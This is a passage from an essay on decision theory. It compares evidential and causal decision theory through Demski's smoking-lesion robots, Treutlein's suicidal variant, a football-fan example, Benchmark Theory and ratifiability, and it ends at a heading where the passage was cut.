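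Their specification also fails to reproduce the rates in the story. If FDT recommends shooting, the proportion who shoot is 1 − (1 − *x*)*y* among carriers and 1 − *xy* among others. For these to equal 80% and 10%, the probability *y* would have to be 1.1, which is impossible. The rates would fit with *y* = 0.9 and *x* = 8/9 if FDT recommended not shooting, but it actually recommends shooting. One can easily fix this by setting *y* = 0.9 and giving the shoot wiring to seven ninths of carriers and to nobody else. Still, the mismatch shows how easily an author can stipulate statistics that conflict with the theory being tested.

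### Demski's robots

A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument, usually for a view one doubts. Demski wants to know whether any problem requires causal reasoning. He suspects that an agent can solve the usual examples by using EDT to choose its policy early enough.

XOR Blackmail is one of these examples. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. For an EDT agent who has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the agent pays. Levinstein and Soares use this case against EDT instead of the smoking lesion, partly because the tickle defence doesn't apply to it.

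Demski points out that updateless EDT solves XOR Blackmail. Before any letter arrives, the choice between a policy of paying and one of refusing gives no information about termites. The policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 whenever the house has no termites, so the agent adopts the policy of refusing. To make a case for CDT, Demski therefore needs a problem that EDT gets wrong even when it chooses a policy in advance.

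The smoking-lesion steelman starts from the idea behind the tickle defence, that EDT and CDT agree when an agent knows everything that feeds into its decision. Without that knowledge, CDT might correct EDT's error by cutting the connection that full self-knowledge would have screened off. To test this, the steelman describes robots that use one input they don't know about.

Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its model of the world, and a decision module, which combines this model with the robot's utility function to score the available acts. The epistemic module has no information about the utility function and can't observe the decision module's calculations. The robot therefore calculates with its utility function but can learn which function it has only from its own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares's smoker has the same limitation, but Demski works out what happens when a whole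 population has it.

There are two types of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because it costs money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes, and no others. The robots know all of this, but they can't see the list, so they can't use their own serial numbers to learn their type.

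| Robot and act | Value if the hunter destroys it | Value if the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover and no other robots, so half of these outcomes never occur. The robots still include those outcomes in their calculations because they don't know which type they are.

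Demski also supposes that every robot smokes with at least a small probability ε, whatever its calculation recommends. This "exploration" ensures that some robots of each type smoke, so the probability of destruction given smoking is always defined.

This design avoids the complaint about the ordinary problem because every robot can follow EDT and Demski doesn't have to stipulate how many of them smoke. The two types may behave differently because they put different utilities into the same calculation, and the resulting smoking rates determine what smoking is evidence of.

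### How often the robots smoke

Write P(D | smoke) for the probability that the hunter destroys a robot, given that it smokes. For a smoke-lover, EDT scores the acts as follows:

Smoking: 10 − 100 × P(D | smoke)

Abstaining: −100 × P(D | abstain)

Smoking scores higher than abstaining if it raises the probability of destruction by less than 0.1. The two simplest patterns of behaviour are unstable. If all robots smoked only when exploring, smoking would give no information about a robot's type, and every smoke-lover would want to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked and the other robots almost never did, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed, and no smoke-lover would want to smoke.

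So the smoke-lovers must smoke just often enough to make the two acts score the same. A commenter on Demski's post worked out how often this is, for a population in which smoke-lovers make up a share *n* of the robots. Suppose the other robots smoke with probability ε and the smoke-lovers with probability *k*ε. Smoking is then rare, so the probability of destruction given abstaining is almost exactly *n*. Given smoking, it is:

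P(D | smoke) = nk / (nk + 1 − n)

The smoke-lovers are indifferent when this equals *n* + 0.1. Solving for *k* gives:

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

In Demski's population, *n* is 0.5, so *k* is 1.5. If ε is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time and the others 1%. Out of 100,000 robots, 750 smoke-lovers and 500 others smoke. Smoke-lovers make up 60% of the robots that smoke and just under 50% of those that abstain. For a smoke-lover, smoking scores 10 − 60 = −50, and abstaining scores about the same.

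The other robots score smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so they smoke only when exploring. They would want to smoke only if smoking were strong enough evidence that they were not smoke-lovers. At *n* = 0.5, smoke-lovers would have to smoke less than about 96% as often as the others.

A robot whose two scores are equal has no reason to smoke 1.5% of the time rather than at some other rate. Demski suggests that a little random noise in the robots' calculations could produce this rate. If smoke-lovers smoked more often than this, smoking would become worse news and fewer of them would do it, and the reverse would happen if they smoked less often.

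The size of ε doesn't affect *k*. Rarer exploration doesn't change the composition of the smokers, so smoking remains just as worrying. Similarly, greater confidence didn't help the agent that was 99% sure of following EDT exactly.

The formula for *k* works only when *n* is below 0.9. Above this, smoking can't raise the probability of destruction from *n* to *n* + 0.1, because no probability can exceed 1. Smoke-lovers then smoke much more often than ε. Almost every robot that smokes is a smoke-lover, so smoking scores about −90, and the smoke-lovers smoke just often enough to reduce P(D | abstain) to 0.9. If *p* is the probability that a smoke-lover smokes:

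n(1 − p) / (1 − np) = 0.9, so p = 10 − 9/n

When 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, for example, *p* is about 0.53. The commenter ran a simulation, and its results matched both formulas.

The same formulas show that a smoke-loving EDT robot needs accurate knowledge of its own type to smoke reliably. A robot that knew it was a smoke-lover would expect destruction whatever it did, score smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, and smoke. Suppose instead that each robot in the half-and-half population gets an indication of its type that is right 80% of the time. Among the robots that seem to be smoke-lovers, 80% are, so *n* is 0.8 for this group. The smoke-lovers in it still smoke only 2.25 times as often as they would by exploration alone. They smoke about 53% of the time if the indication is 95% accurate, and about 91% of the time if it is 99% accurate.

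### Do the CDT robots do better?

A CDT robot assigns destruction a probability of 0.5 whether it considers smoking or abstaining. A smoke-lover calculates an expected utility of 10 − 50 = −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it smokes. The hunter then destroys it, leaving it with −90. An EDT smoke-lover in Demski's population almost always abstains, which leaves it with −100. Its average is −99.85 if ε is 1%. The other robots do equally well under either theory, apart from the utility they occasionally lose by exploring.

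EDT's defenders often ask "Why ain'cha rich?" of people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers usually leave with far more money. Among Demski's robots, though, those that follow CDT are richer. This seems a fair comparison of the two theories, because following CDT doesn't make the hunter any more likely to come. The hunter responds only to a serial number, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to how the agent will choose.

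An evidentialist could prefer to compare robots by what they do. In the EDT population, robots that smoke average about −54.4 and those that abstain average about −50, but the smokers do worse only because more of them are smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover that smokes gets 10 more than one that abstains. The evidentialist can correctly reply that a robot doesn't know its own type and has to decide on the information it has. That explains why the EDT robot abstains, but abstaining still leaves smoke-lovers worse off.

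In a comment on Demski's post, Johannes Treutlein doubts that the case is decisive against EDT and gives a version with different payoffs in which CDT goes wrong. He thinks the problem is how the robots calculate expected utility. When a smoke-lover considers being spared by the hunter, it is considering a case in which it would have been the other type of robot, which values smoking at −1. Yet it still values smoking in that case at +10. It calculates probabilities as if it didn't know its type, but uses utilities that depend on its type.

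Treutlein suggests that a robot that doesn't know its utility function would ordinarily evaluate each possible case using the utility function it has in that case. He doesn't apply this to Demski's payoffs. With those payoffs, smoking is worth −90 to a smoke-lover, which the hunter will destroy, and −1 to any other robot, which the hunter will spare. If each type is equally likely, smoking has an expected utility of −45.5 and abstaining has one of −50. Both types reach this result, so all the robots smoke, and the evidential problem disappears because smoking gives no information about a robot's type.

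The other robots now pay 1 for something they don't want, because no robot acts on its own utility function any more. In Demski's design each robot does act on its own function, which is also why its act reveals its type. Treutlein is right that EDT itself doesn't require the mismatch. The steelman still shows what EDT recommends to an agent whose utilities depend on a fact but whose probabilities are not conditioned on it, and people with poor self-knowledge may sometimes be in that position.

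### Choosing a policy in advance

Demski says that updateless reasoning doesn't change the result. In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner can choose a policy before the letter arrives. The robots receive no letter, and their decision modules contain a utility function from the start, so there is no earlier point at which they know less and could choose a better policy.

Demski doesn't score any policies, but his payoffs are enough to check the claim. Suppose a robot chooses among three policies at the start of its existence, and that its choice gives it no information about its type. The second policy requires something in the robot that can respond to its real utility function later on. With equal numbers of each type, the scores are:

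| Policy | Score for a smoke-lover | Score for another robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoke | −50 | −50 |
| Smoke if a smoke-lover | −45 | −50.5 |
| Always smoke | −40 | −51 |

For example, a smoke-lover scores "smoke if a smoke-lover" as 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45. It prefers "always smoke" because its utility function values smoking at +10 even in the case where it turns out to be the other type, which is the mismatch Treutlein described.

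The two types rank the policies in opposite orders, so a robot's choice of policy gives information about its type. If all smoke-lovers chose "always smoke" and all other robots chose "never smoke", any robot that chose "always smoke" would be certain to be destroyed. For a smoke-lover, that policy would score −90 and "never smoke" would score 0. If robots chose "always smoke" only when exploring, the choice would give no information about type, and smoke-lovers would prefer "always smoke" by 10. The calculation is the same as it was for acts, so if these two policies are the only options, smoke-lovers again choose "always smoke" only 1.5 times as often as the others.

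The conditional policy gives a smoke-lover even less reason to risk revealing its type. It scores only 5 more than never smoking if it reveals nothing, and it scores worse than −50 if it raises the probability that the agent is a smoke-lover above about 0.56. Demski's claim therefore holds for all three policies.

There is a position from which the conditional policy looks best, but no robot occupies it. Imagine a designer who chooses one policy for all the robots before giving them their types, and who wants each robot to do well by its own utility function. Averaged over the two types, never smoking scores −50, always smoking scores −45.5, and smoking only if a smoke-lover scores −45. To get these figures, the designer has to add up the utilities of two different kinds of agent. A robot choosing for itself has only its own function to go by, however early it chooses. (Whether UDT, as a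 theory about programs and the worlds that contain them, can take the designer's position is a separate question.)

One commenter on Demski's post argued that the answer depends on what counts as a policy. The commenter agreed with Demski about policies that are self-contained programs, but thought that if a policy can call the robot's real utility function, there is an equilibrium in which both types rewrite themselves to follow CDT. The robots would choose CDT before knowing their type, and each would later smoke or abstain according to what it really valued. The commenter admitted that there would also be bad equilibria, such as one in which the other robots kept EDT and the smoke-lovers chose randomly between the theories. These seemed to depend on a peculiarity of the example, in which smoke-lovers have a reason to leave EDT and the other robots are exactly indifferent.

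A reply pointed out that the other robots do have a reason not to switch. They don't know their own type, so as far as they can tell, a CDT successor with access to their real utility function might smoke, which they would consider a waste.

The table supports the reply. Switching to CDT with access to the real utility function amounts to choosing "smoke if a smoke-lover", which the other robots score at −50.5, compared with −50 for never smoking. That small difference is enough to make them refuse. The commenter would have been right that they had no reason either way if smoking did not lower their utility. The smoke-lovers are also a problem for the proposed equilibrium if "always smoke" is available, because they prefer it to the conditional policy.

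The reply also discussed whether the other robots could build a CDT successor with a dislike of smoking written directly into it. That choice would be evidence about their real utility function, which would probably cancel any reason to switch. Combining the real function with a written one seemed no better, because any useful choice of policy would reveal too much about the robot's motives. The commenter accepted the criticism and added that a robot that didn't commit itself permanently wouldn't trust its future self to carry on with the plan.

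### How much depends on the robots' design

Another commenter tried to find a less artificial case in which EDT goes wrong. An agent must decide whether to attempt a mission. Success is worth 100, failure −1,000, and not trying 0. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of success. It can first do a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and will change this probability to either 1% or 99%. Calculating first and then trying only if the answer is 99% has an expected value of 34.5. Trying without calculating has an expected value of −450.

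The commenter argued that an EDT agent couldn't always calculate first. If it did, it would try only when the calculation gave 99%. Trying would then be evidence that the calculation had given 99%, so the agent could value trying at 89 and skip the calculation.

A reply rejected this because an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't yet done the calculation. Exploration rarely makes the agent act without calculating, but when it does, the agent does badly. The agent bases its expectations about skipping the calculation on those cases, so it calculates whenever it isn't exploring. The commenter accepted that the example had mixed up two ways of dividing the process into calculation and action, but concluded that it was still useful for showing how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

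The mission's unknown probability doesn't affect the agent's decision until the agent has calculated it, whereas a robot's utility function affects its decision while hidden from its epistemic module. Demski admits that this is "simply a bad agent design", and says he would prefer an example without this flaw but doesn't have one. He doesn't think the design is an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, or an especially poor model of one way people can be ignorant of their own values. But he allows that the result may depend on the details of this kind of ignorance. If it does, the remedy could be to keep EDT and give the epistemic module access to the utility function.

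## Does causal decision theory do better when the agent's motives are hidden from it?

In Demski's robot case, smoke-lovers that follow CDT end up about 10 better off than smoke-lovers that follow EDT. Johannes Treutlein's comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* changes the payoffs so that EDT does better than CDT. Demski later called this version the suicidal smoking lesion.

The two types of robot are still equally common and still don't know their own type. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot, as before, but now no robot cares whether it survives. A smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 units of happiness, then becomes ill and loses 100. If the hunter arrives before the illness, the smoke-lover keeps the 10. The other robots always lose 100 by smoking.

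| Robot and act | Value if the hunter destroys it | Value if the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that knew its type would smoke, because it would know that the hunter was coming. Let *p* be the probability that a robot gives to being a smoke-lover before it considers its act. For a smoke-lover, CDT scores smoking as follows:

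10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

At even odds this is −40, so the robot abstains. It smokes only if *p* is above 0.9.

An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other robots have nothing to gain from smoking, whatever they believe about their type, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. Treutlein puts this probability at about 1, which gives smoking a score of +10. The robot therefore smokes and gets 10.

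CDT gave the right answer in Demski's version because a smoke-lover's utility function favoured smoking by 10 whether or not the hunter came, so any probability would have led to the same choice. In Treutlein's version the probability matters, and CDT gives half the weight to an outcome that never happens, in which the hunter spares a smoke-lover. It helps if the robot is surer of its type, but Treutlein notes that unless it is certain, there are always payoffs for which CDT wrongly abstains. At *p* = 0.99, for example, CDT abstains if smoking would lower the robot's utility by more than 990 in the outcome that never happens.

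EDT's success depends on what the robots expect of each other. Suppose that, as in Demski's version, every robot occasionally smokes at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only on those occasions, half of all smokers would be smoke-lovers. Smoking would then score −40 under EDT too, and the smoke-lovers would keep abstaining. EDT favours smoking only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the others. The smoke-lovers in a population of EDT robots could therefore settle into either smoking or abstaining, and they get the 10 only if they smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about EDT in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that is certain from the start that it will take one box can't evaluate taking two.

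### Whose utilities belong in the sum?

Treutlein doesn't think that CDT fails here because it has the causal structure wrong. He blames the mismatch between the robots' probabilities and their utilities. Under the alternative he suggests, a robot uses the utilities of whichever type it is considering:

E(U | a) = P(S | a) × E(U_S | S, a) + P(N | a) × E(U_N | N, a)

S means the robot is a smoke-lover, and N means it is the other type. Their utility functions are U_S and U_N. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Both types get this result, so both abstain, and abstaining gives no information about type. CDT also favors abstaining if it uses the same utilities.

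The formula is the more coherent way to calculate, and it ends the disagreement between the theories, but it doesn't get the smoke-lovers their 10. The best arrangement is for smoke-lovers to smoke and the others to abstain, and a formula that gives both types the same answer can't produce that. The mismatched calculation sometimes can, because a robot's utility function carries information about its type, and the mismatch lets that information affect the act even though the robot can't consult it directly. This helps EDT smoke-lovers in Treutlein's version. In Demski's version, CDT smoke-lovers smoke under either calculation, and the mismatch helps the other robots by keeping them from smoking, which would lose them 1.

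Sjölander distinguishes CDT from "personal decision theory". As he defines CDT, it maximises the average utility that an act would produce across a population whose members may have different utilities. The −45 is an average of this kind. Personal decision theory instead tells each agent to maximise its own counterfactual utility. He proves that no theory does better than this on average if the agents' models are correct and their choice of theory affects their utility only through their acts. Personal decision theory would have smoke-lovers smoke in both versions, but it would need an accurate model of the robot's own utilities, which the robots don't have.

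### The magic sword

Another commenter on Demski's post thought that CDT was right to abstain, and retold the case to make this more intuitive. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds but makes an evil person extremely itchy for life. A good person values taking the sword at +10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil. An evil person values taking it at 0 if they are good and −100 if they are evil. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0.

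According to the commenter, a good person who thinks most people are evil should leave the sword alone because, as far as they know, they are probably evil too. Someone who introspects a little might notice a warm feeling when imagining heroic deeds and infer that they are good. The commenter calls this "side-channel information", which the problem doesn't include. If people could learn about their motives only by seeing what they decided, the case for leaving the sword alone would be very strong.

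The commenter adds that CDT recommends taking the sword if most people are good. With these payoffs, however, CDT recommends taking it only if the agent is more than 90% sure of being good. If 60% of people were good, taking the sword would have an expected payoff of −30.

The reply is persuasive as advice to a stranger. If we knew only that someone came from a kingdom that was half evil, we would tell them to leave the sword alone. The reply is less convincing as an objection to EDT. A good person who follows EDT needs no warm feeling beforehand, only the knowledge that evil people leave the sword alone. They can work this out from the payoffs and from how everyone decides. Evil people can work it out too, but it gives them no reason to take the sword.

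The commenter has a stronger case if good people in the kingdom don't usually take the sword. Taking it is then poor evidence of being good, and EDT also recommends leaving it. But if good people do usually take it, a good person who follows CDT gives up 10 and nobody gains anything. Treutlein seems right about that case. The drawback of accepting his argument is that the same kind of inference stops EDT smoke-lovers from smoking in Demski's original version.

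The sword's payoffs also differ slightly from Treutlein's. An evil person values taking the sword at 0 if they suppose they are good, whereas Treutlein's other robots value smoking at −100 in either case. The commenter thought Treutlein's figure should have been 0. The change makes EDT's success more fragile. If 1% of those who take the sword are evil, an evil person values taking it at −1, so a small error in their calculation could lead them to take it. Good people stop taking the sword once more than a tenth of those who take it are evil.

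### The absent-minded football fan

Treutlein's comment nearly persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. Demski later came up with a more everyday example, in which a football fan always forgets which team is their favourite. The fan knows that when they buy merchandise, they almost always impulsively pick their favourite team's. They love having their favourite team's gear and hate having any other team's. They are looking at several teams' mugs and deciding whether to buy one.

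Suppose there are four mugs. The right one is worth +10, a wrong one is worth −10, and the fan picks correctly 95% of the time. For an EDT fan, buying a mug is strong evidence that it is the right one, so each mug scores 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. CDT treats the favourite team as a hidden cause of the choice and ignores the evidence the choice gives about it. Each mug then has a 25% chance of being right and scores 2.5 − 7.5 = −5, so a CDT fan buys nothing.

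This example could face the same complaint as the ordinary smoking lesion. If the fan follows EDT or CDT exactly and doesn't know their favourite team, it is unclear why they would tend to pick the right mug. Demski answers this by adding a tiny bonus to the score of anything from the favourite team. Under EDT, the four mugs tie at 9, so a bonus of 0.001 makes the fan choose the right one. The fan's calculation is otherwise still EDT, and the tendency it relies on is real. Under CDT, the bonus raises the right mug's score only to −4.999, so the fan still buys nothing.

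CDT's answer also depends on which options the fan is choosing between. Suppose the shop makes customers pay before they pick a mug. Once the fan has paid and must take a mug, CDT scores all four equally, so the bonus settles the choice. A CDT fan who can foresee this will pay, because paying causes them to end up with the right mug. The same fan would refuse all four mugs if they had to choose one before paying. This difference seems hard to defend, since the fan's tendency to pick the right mug is the same in both shops.

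The robot and fan cases support Demski's diagnosis that EDT wrongly treats evidence as influence, while CDT discards both. In his original case, EDT smoke-lovers abstain as though that could keep the hunter away. The CDT fan knows that their choice would indicate their favourite team but doesn't use this evidence.

### Comparing an act with its alternative

In his first reply to Treutlein, Demski had tried to combine the strengths of both theories. He suggested scoring each act by its "gain":

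Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(other act))

For each act *a*, the agent supposes that it does *a* and updates its beliefs about the hidden facts. It then holds those beliefs fixed and asks how much worse the other act would have been. It chooses the act for which this difference is larger. The rule works only for choices between two acts, and Demski himself thought it too ad hoc to be right.

In Demski's version of the robot case, smoking always has a gain of 10 for a smoke-lover and abstaining always has a gain of −10, so smoke-lovers smoke. He thought the rule would also work in Treutlein's version, with a gain of 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Treutlein pointed out that the figure for abstaining was wrong. Writing S for being a smoke-lover, the gains are:

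Gain(smoke) = 100 × P(S | smoke) − 90

Gain(abstain) = 90 − 100 × P(S | abstain)

The gain from smoking is at most 10, and only if smoking proves that the robot is a smoke-lover. The gain from abstaining is more than 10 whenever P(S | abstain) is below 0.8. If half the robots are smoke-lovers, and smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, P(S | abstain) is at most 0.5, so the gain from abstaining is at least 40. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, abstaining would show that a robot was the other type, and the gain would be 90. Under the rule, smoke-lovers therefore abstain, as they do under CDT. Demski accepted the correction.

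The gain rule can even do worse than CDT. Suppose that 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers. Smoking scores +5 under CDT, so every smoke-lover smokes. Under the gain rule they can't all smoke, because abstaining would then be evidence of being the other type and would have the larger gain. Instead, about 79% of them smoke, which is the rate at which P(S | abstain) equals 0.8.

The rule fails because a smoke-lover that considers abstaining infers that it is probably the other type, but still uses its own utilities to calculate how much it would then have lost by smoking. It counts avoiding a loss of 90 as a reason to abstain, though no smoke-lover could have suffered that loss.

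### Benchmark Theory

Treutlein noticed that Demski's rule resembled Benchmark Theory, which the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. Wedgwood argues that an agent should compare its options only within each possible state of the world, because it can't affect which state it is in. For a choice between two options, the benchmark in each state is the average of their values. The theory scores an option by how far its value is above or below the benchmark in each state, weighted by the probability of that state given that the agent chooses the option. With two options, this score is half of Demski's gain, so both rules always select the same option.

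In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark whether or not the million is there, so Benchmark Theory recommends it, as CDT does. The two theories disagree in Egan's Psychopath Button. Pressing a button kills all psychopaths, which is worth +10 to someone who isn't one and −90 to someone who is. Not pressing is worth 0. The agent is confident that it isn't a psychopath but believes that only a psychopath would press. Given the agent's initial probabilities, CDT recommends pressing, which Egan and Wedgwood think is clearly wrong. Under Benchmark Theory, pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −5, so it recommends not pressing.

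Treutlein's case is the reverse of this one. Whether the agent presses the button or refrains, its act is evidence that it chose wrongly, so Benchmark Theory recommends the smaller mistake. In the robot case, each act is evidence that it was the right choice, and the theory recommends the act that seems right by the larger margin. If all smoke-lovers smoke, smoking scores +5 and abstaining +45, but abstaining scores higher only because of a possibility that isn't real for a smoke-lover.

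Wolfgang Schwarz finds other odd results in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. If killing all psychopaths is worth +100 instead of +10 to a non-psychopath, refraining scores −50 and pressing still scores −45, so the theory recommends pressing, even though pressing is as likely as before to kill the agent. The recommendation also changes if the agent has a third option that is worse than both others in every state, worth −210 to a psychopath and −10 to anyone else. If the benchmark is the average of all three options, pressing scores +10 and refraining scores 0. Wedgwood avoids this by excluding any option that another option beats in every state. Schwarz replies that this exclusion needs its own justification, because without it the theory sometimes recommends such an option.

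### Ahmed's intransitivity objection

In his reply to Demski, Treutlein also suspected that the gain rule would lead to circular preferences, and pointed to Arif Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012). Ahmed argues that anyone who refuses to press in Egan's case must violate the transitivity of preference in another case. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

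The argument adds a second button. Button A is Egan's. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it costs a small fee, and pressing it isn't evidence of being a psychopath. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, gives B a value of −91 for psychopaths and +9 for everyone else. Suppose the probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 for someone who presses A and 0.05 for anyone else. Benchmark Theory then scores each pair of options as follows:

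| Options | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | +0.5 and −0.5 | A |
| B or nothing | +2 and −2 | B |
| A or nothing | −42.5 and −2.5 | Nothing |

The agent prefers A to B, B to nothing, and nothing to A. With these figures, EDT and CDT avoid this cycle because each gives an option the same score whatever it is compared with. EDT scores A at −85, B at 4 and nothing at 0. CDT, using the initial probability of 0.05, scores them at 5, 4 and 0.

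Ahmed considers intransitive preferences untenable, so he rejects the intuition against pressing A and concludes that Egan's case doesn't refute CDT. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, uses the same argument against two-boxing. He agrees that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem is committed to pressing A. Such a person prefers whatever is better in every state, so they must prefer A to B. B is better than doing nothing, so A must still be a rational choice when B isn't available. But Noonan is sure that pressing A is irrational, and concludes that two-boxing is too. Both arguments count against Wedgwood, who recommends two-boxing but not pressing A.

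Wedgwood accepts that his theory gives circular preferences, and gives his own example with three boxes of money. He replies that an agent faces only one set of options at a time. A choice between A and B differs from a choice between A and nothing, and he sees no reason why the rankings should be consistent with each other. Schwarz, who defends CDT, rejects Ahmed's argument for a related reason. He argues that what an agent should expect of itself depends on its options, so pressing A can have different values in different choices.

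These replies weaken the objection from transitivity, but they don't help with Treutlein's robots. The robots face a single choice between two acts, and under Benchmark Theory, smoke-lovers should still give up the 10.

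## Do the two theories agree once an agent can foresee its own choice?

Under Demski's gain rule, smoke-lovers gave up the 10 because they counted a large loss that only the other type of robot could suffer. In a follow-up to his original post, Demski proposed a rule that avoids this. The agent should choose an act a* that meets the following condition:

a* maximises E(U | do(a), A = a*) over the available acts a

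The agent supposes that it will do a* and treats this as evidence about the hidden facts. It then holds the resulting beliefs fixed and compares the effects of all its options. If a* is best or ties for best, the choice is stable. Demski took the idea from game theory, where a mediator may privately recommend a move to each player. The recommendations form a "correlated equilibrium" if no player wants to depart from their recommended move after hearing it.

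### Stable choices for the robots and the fan

In Demski's original case, smoking is worth 10 more to a smoke-lover whether or not the hunter comes, so nothing it learns from its choice can matter. A smoke-lover that expected to abstain would want to switch, and one that expected to smoke would not, so smoking is its only stable choice. For the other robots, the only stable choice is to abstain.

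Treutlein's version has two stable choices for smoke-lovers. Suppose half of the smoke-lovers smoke and the other robots almost never do. A smoke-lover that expects to smoke is nearly certain of its type, so smoking scores about +10 and abstaining 0. A smoke-lover that expects to abstain thinks there is only a one-third chance that it is a smoke-lover. Smoking then scores about −57, so it still prefers to abstain. As under EDT, smoking is stable only if enough smoke-lovers smoke.

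The absent-minded football fan has five stable choices: the four mugs and buying nothing. A fan about to take a particular mug has good evidence that it is the right one and wouldn't swap it. A fan about to leave without a mug has no such evidence and is content to leave. The rule permits all five choices, so Demski has to assume that whatever process selects among them happens to select the right mug.

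### Ratifiability

Demski soon realised that his rule was an old one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, had called such choices "ratifiable". He wanted EDT to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where it is the only ratifiable choice. Someone about to take one box expects to find the million in it, and so expects that taking both would add $1,000. Someone about to take both expects the opaque box to be empty, and so expects to lose $1,000 by switching.

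Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. Let U(B | A) be the score that CDT would give to act B if the agent had just learned that it was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if:

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B

The left-hand side equals EDT's ordinary score for A, so EDT uses the right figure for the act under consideration but compares it with the wrong figure for the alternative. In the ordinary smoking lesion, EDT scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −5.9. But someone about to smoke has a 50% chance of having the lesion, and for that person abstaining would score −50, which is worse than smoking's −40. Only smoking is ratifiable.

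With two options, an act is ratifiable if its gain is not negative. Demski's earlier rule went further and required the act with the larger gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal decision theory*, Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have since proposed the same comparison under the name "degrees of ratifiability". Jack Spencer objects that this comparison can forbid an option that the agent will choose, even when that option has the best prospects given what choosing it reveals. Treutlein's smoke-lovers are an example.

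### Several ratifiable choices, or none

EDT's original mistake can return when an agent has several ratifiable choices and takes the one with the highest expected utility, as seems natural. Demski supposes that smoke-lovers in Treutlein's version also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. If half of them smoke, choosing to smoke has an expected utility of 10 − 1,000 = −990. Choosing to abstain has one of about −333, because a robot that abstains is probably the other type. The agent would therefore abstain, even though it is a smoke-lover whatever it does and abstaining only keeps it from finding out.

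Demski next considered using CDT to select among the stable choices, but it isn't clear which beliefs the agent should use. If it starts with a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, smoking scores −540 and abstaining −500, so it abstains. If it uses the beliefs it would have if it chose to smoke, smoking scores −990 and abstaining −1,000, so it smokes. Demski concluded that selecting a stable choice is the same problem as the original one of choosing an act, and that he had no separate answer to it.

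Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In Murder Lesion, shooting scores −16.7 for a person who is about to shoot and 7.9 for one who is about to refrain, so each would prefer the other act. Following James Joyce, Demski lets such an agent choose a probability for each act (a "mixed strategy") and then pick one at random with those probabilities. The mathematics that guarantees an equilibrium in game theory also guarantees a stable mixed strategy here. Skyrms warns that this solution isn't always available, because randomising may carry a penalty or an opponent may be able to predict the result of the random draw.

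### When EDT and CDT permit the same strategies

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability for the benefit of EDT, but defenders of CDT have adopted it to deal with cases like Murder Lesion. Demski proved that if both theories require it, they permit exactly the same mixed strategies. He makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives every act at least a small probability ε.
2. When the agent compares its acts, it already knows which mixed strategy it has chosen.
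3. Nothing except the chosen strategy directly influences the act.

The first assumption is that the agent explores, as Demski's robots do. Skyrms shows that without exploration, an agent in Newcomb's problem that knows in advance it will maximise causal expected utility must already be certain that it will two-box. EDT then has no defined score for one-boxing.

The proof is short. Write D for the chosen strategy and K for the hidden facts. If the lesion affects the choice of strategy, the graph is:

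act ← D ← lesion → cancer

Once the agent knows D, only chance determines the act A. A random draw that nothing else influences provides no evidence about the lesion, so P(K | A, D) = P(K | D). EDT uses the first probability and CDT the second, so the two theories agree on the score of each act, and a strategy that is stable under one is stable under the other.

This covers some cases in which the tickle defence failed, such as the lesion that makes carriers more likely to give in to a craving. An agent that knows it has a 99% chance of smoking has already learned whatever its disposition reveals about the lesion. Its actual choice gives no further evidence about the lesion, so smoking scores 10 more than abstaining under both theories.

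The result also means that Demski's robots need to know less. They don't need direct access to their utility functions if the epistemic module can foresee the decision module's strategy, perhaps from experience or by studying the program. In the stable pattern under EDT, the robots knew the smoking rate for each type but not their own rate. If they had known it, the smoke-lovers would have smoked.

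Demski adds that if the agent knows its strategy only approximately, its act provides a little evidence, but that evidence shrinks to nothing as the agent's estimate improves. In Demski's account, the agent also doesn't need to randomise deliberately. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a skilled predictor will move away from any choice as soon as they become confident of making it. Their remaining uncertainty can take the place of a mixed strategy, provided it varies smoothly with whatever influences it.

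### What agreement costs in Newcomb's problem

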